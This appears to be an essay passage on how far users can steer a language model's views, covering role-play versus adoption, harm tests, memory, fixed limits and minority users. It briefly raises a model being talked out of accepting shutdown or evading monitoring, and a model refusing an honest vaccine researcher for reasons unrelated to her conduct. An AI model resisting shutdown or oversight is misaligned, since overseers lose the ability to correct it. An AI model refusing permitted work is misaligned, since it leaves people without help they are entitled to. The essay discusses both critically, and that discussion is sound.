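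A model's stated values are an unusual subject for steering because no outside fact settles them and the user didn't write them. A user should be able to question them, get a straight answer and have the model play a character who rejects them. But if a user could talk a model out of accepting shutdown, the model would endanger people outside that conversation. Only the developer should be able to change limits such as this, through training or revised rules that others can inspect. KIberblick reports that OpenAI's new section on human oversight requires its models to stay correctable and not to evade monitoring or shutdown. That rule keeps the models open to correction by the people responsible for them, which is the authorised steering that Hoscilowicz had in mind.

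### Writing a view and adopting it

Much legitimate work requires a model to express views it shouldn't adopt. A novelist needs a convincing bigoted character, a debate student needs arguments for a position she dislikes, and a moderator needs examples of hate speech to train a filter. A psychologist who studies prejudice may need slanted crime reports to test whether readers notice the slant. Banning such text would prevent the model from helping any of them.

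Adoption is visible in the model's later behavior. If the student asks a neutral question about the same group after finishing her speech, the answer should match the one she would have received before it. A developer can test this by asking the neutral question before and after the request, and again in a new conversation to catch anything saved to memory. The test should include tasks as well as questions, since Geng and colleagues found that a model's statements can change without its choices of tools changing, and vice versa.

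The personas that Sturgeon and colleagues induced in Llama changed what it wrote much more than how it represented false claims internally, which is encouraging. Marking the task's boundaries clearly, for example by stating that the speech is finished, might also help, as markers did with the Hitler persona.

A text can do harm whether or not the model adopts the view it expresses. Kirk and colleagues include in their list of malicious uses a model adapted to write misogynistic comments for someone to post on forums. Those comments can harm the women who read them, whatever the model would have said if asked neutrally. So when a user requests a view, the model should set aside its objective default but still apply the harm test. A speech by an invented villain passes that test, but a false notice that a real, named person is a thief does not, even when the user labels the request as fiction.

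### Where the tests conflict

A hostile user can supply court reports that pass the fact check but still lead to a harmful draft. The harm test therefore has to apply to the new draft's conclusion, not to the reports. A court reporter or criminologist needs the reports but not the conclusion.

Users can also have the right to decide something for themselves and still harm others by steering the model on it. A patient has the right to refuse a vaccine, but during an outbreak her choice is partly other people's concern. The model can respect her decision and still not help her write a leaflet that misstates the risk to her neighbours. Members of a group may use a word about themselves that they would resent from others, and the model usually can't verify who is typing. Wrongly trusting a user's claim about who they are does little damage in a private poem and more in a public notice, so the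 amount of proof required can depend on the likely audience.

Lasting memory creates a different problem, because it would keep a slander as well as the hospital user's correction. The system could allow lasting notes about the user's own work and preferences, but hold lasting judgements about other people to the standard for checkable facts. This would keep most of the benefit. It would also block a few honest warnings, such as a user's note that a contractor had cheated her, unless the memory recorded the warning as her own experience.

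### Objections to fixed limits

Adults resent being managed by software, and many fixed limits look paternalistic. OpenAI shares some of this worry. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, its new Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out a consequence the user has missed, or suggest waiting before sending an angry email, but the user still decides. This is a good approach to choices that affect only the user. Limits that protect third parties aren't paternalistic, because they don't depend on a judgment about what is good for the user.

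Some of these limits are still paternalistic. Rules that vary with a user's age are openly protective. An honest vaccine researcher also loses useful help when a model refuses her for reasons unrelated to her conduct. The refusal is meant to make everyone safer, but that is little comfort if her work would also have saved lives. Access through an institution that can vouch for her would reduce the problem, although it would favour researchers at well-connected institutions.

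A deeper complaint is that a handful of companies impose their values on everyone. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany praises the openness of Anthropic's constitution but points out that it generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and operators. OpenAI has asked the public where it disagrees with the new Spec, and Microsoft wants comments on its draft, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Consultation helps, but the company still chooses which comments to act on. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance yet exists for writing such documents, and they list eight open problems.

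Removing the limits wouldn't remove the companies' influence, because a model without rules still has defaults, such as assuming that a wedding is a Western one. Narrow limits, published reasons and a real choice of providers all help reduce how much a company decides alone. The tiers that Kirk and colleagues propose would also leave the most serious prohibitions to law. Choice helps less if every large provider adopts the same limit, because users then can't avoid a mistaken rule by switching between them.

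Such a mistake could last a long time. Forethought points out that these documents are slow to change, so rules written now will probably govern later, more capable models. Fixed limits can also protect errors directly, as happened when Tan and colleagues trained Llama only to resist persuasion. If a model treats an outdated medical guideline as safety advice, a doctor who knows better can't correct it, which endangers patients.

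The best reply is to set fixed limits on what a model will do and let evidence change what it believes about the world. A ban on helping to make a weapon doesn't depend on any particular theory of disease, but medical guidance depends on current knowledge, so it needs a date, a named source and a way for the doctor to report a fault to people who can check it. Until they have checked it, the model can tell her that newer guidance may exist and help her find it. Limits and beliefs can't always be separated cleanly, because deciding what counts as dangerous help also requires facts. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Such examples would give little help to a reviewer looking for a misplaced limit, either.

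Minority users have the most reason to complain about a model's defaults, which fit them worst. Kirk and colleagues warn that minoritised communities may need more personalisation than others and so do more of the work of adapting the system. If a model marks a dialect as bad English, its speakers have to object every time, unpaid, while speakers of the standard form never notice the problem. If the model strictly resisted user steering, dialect speakers would lose even the ability to correct it.

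But minorities are also the most likely targets of planted judgements. A model that accepted any user's account of a group would accept a hostile user's account as readily as a member's. If the model inferred who belongs to which group in order to give members more say, it would bring back the profiling that Kirk and colleagues list among the risks of personalisation. It would also treat one member as a spokesperson for people who may disagree with her.

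It would be fairer to give every user full control over how the model addresses and describes them, and to let them keep that setting without having to explain it. Corrections about the whole group should go to the company. If many speakers of the dialect report the same fault, the company should pay people who know the dialect to examine the reports, then change the default for everyone. Users who never complained would also benefit, and nobody would have to argue for the same correction in each new chat.
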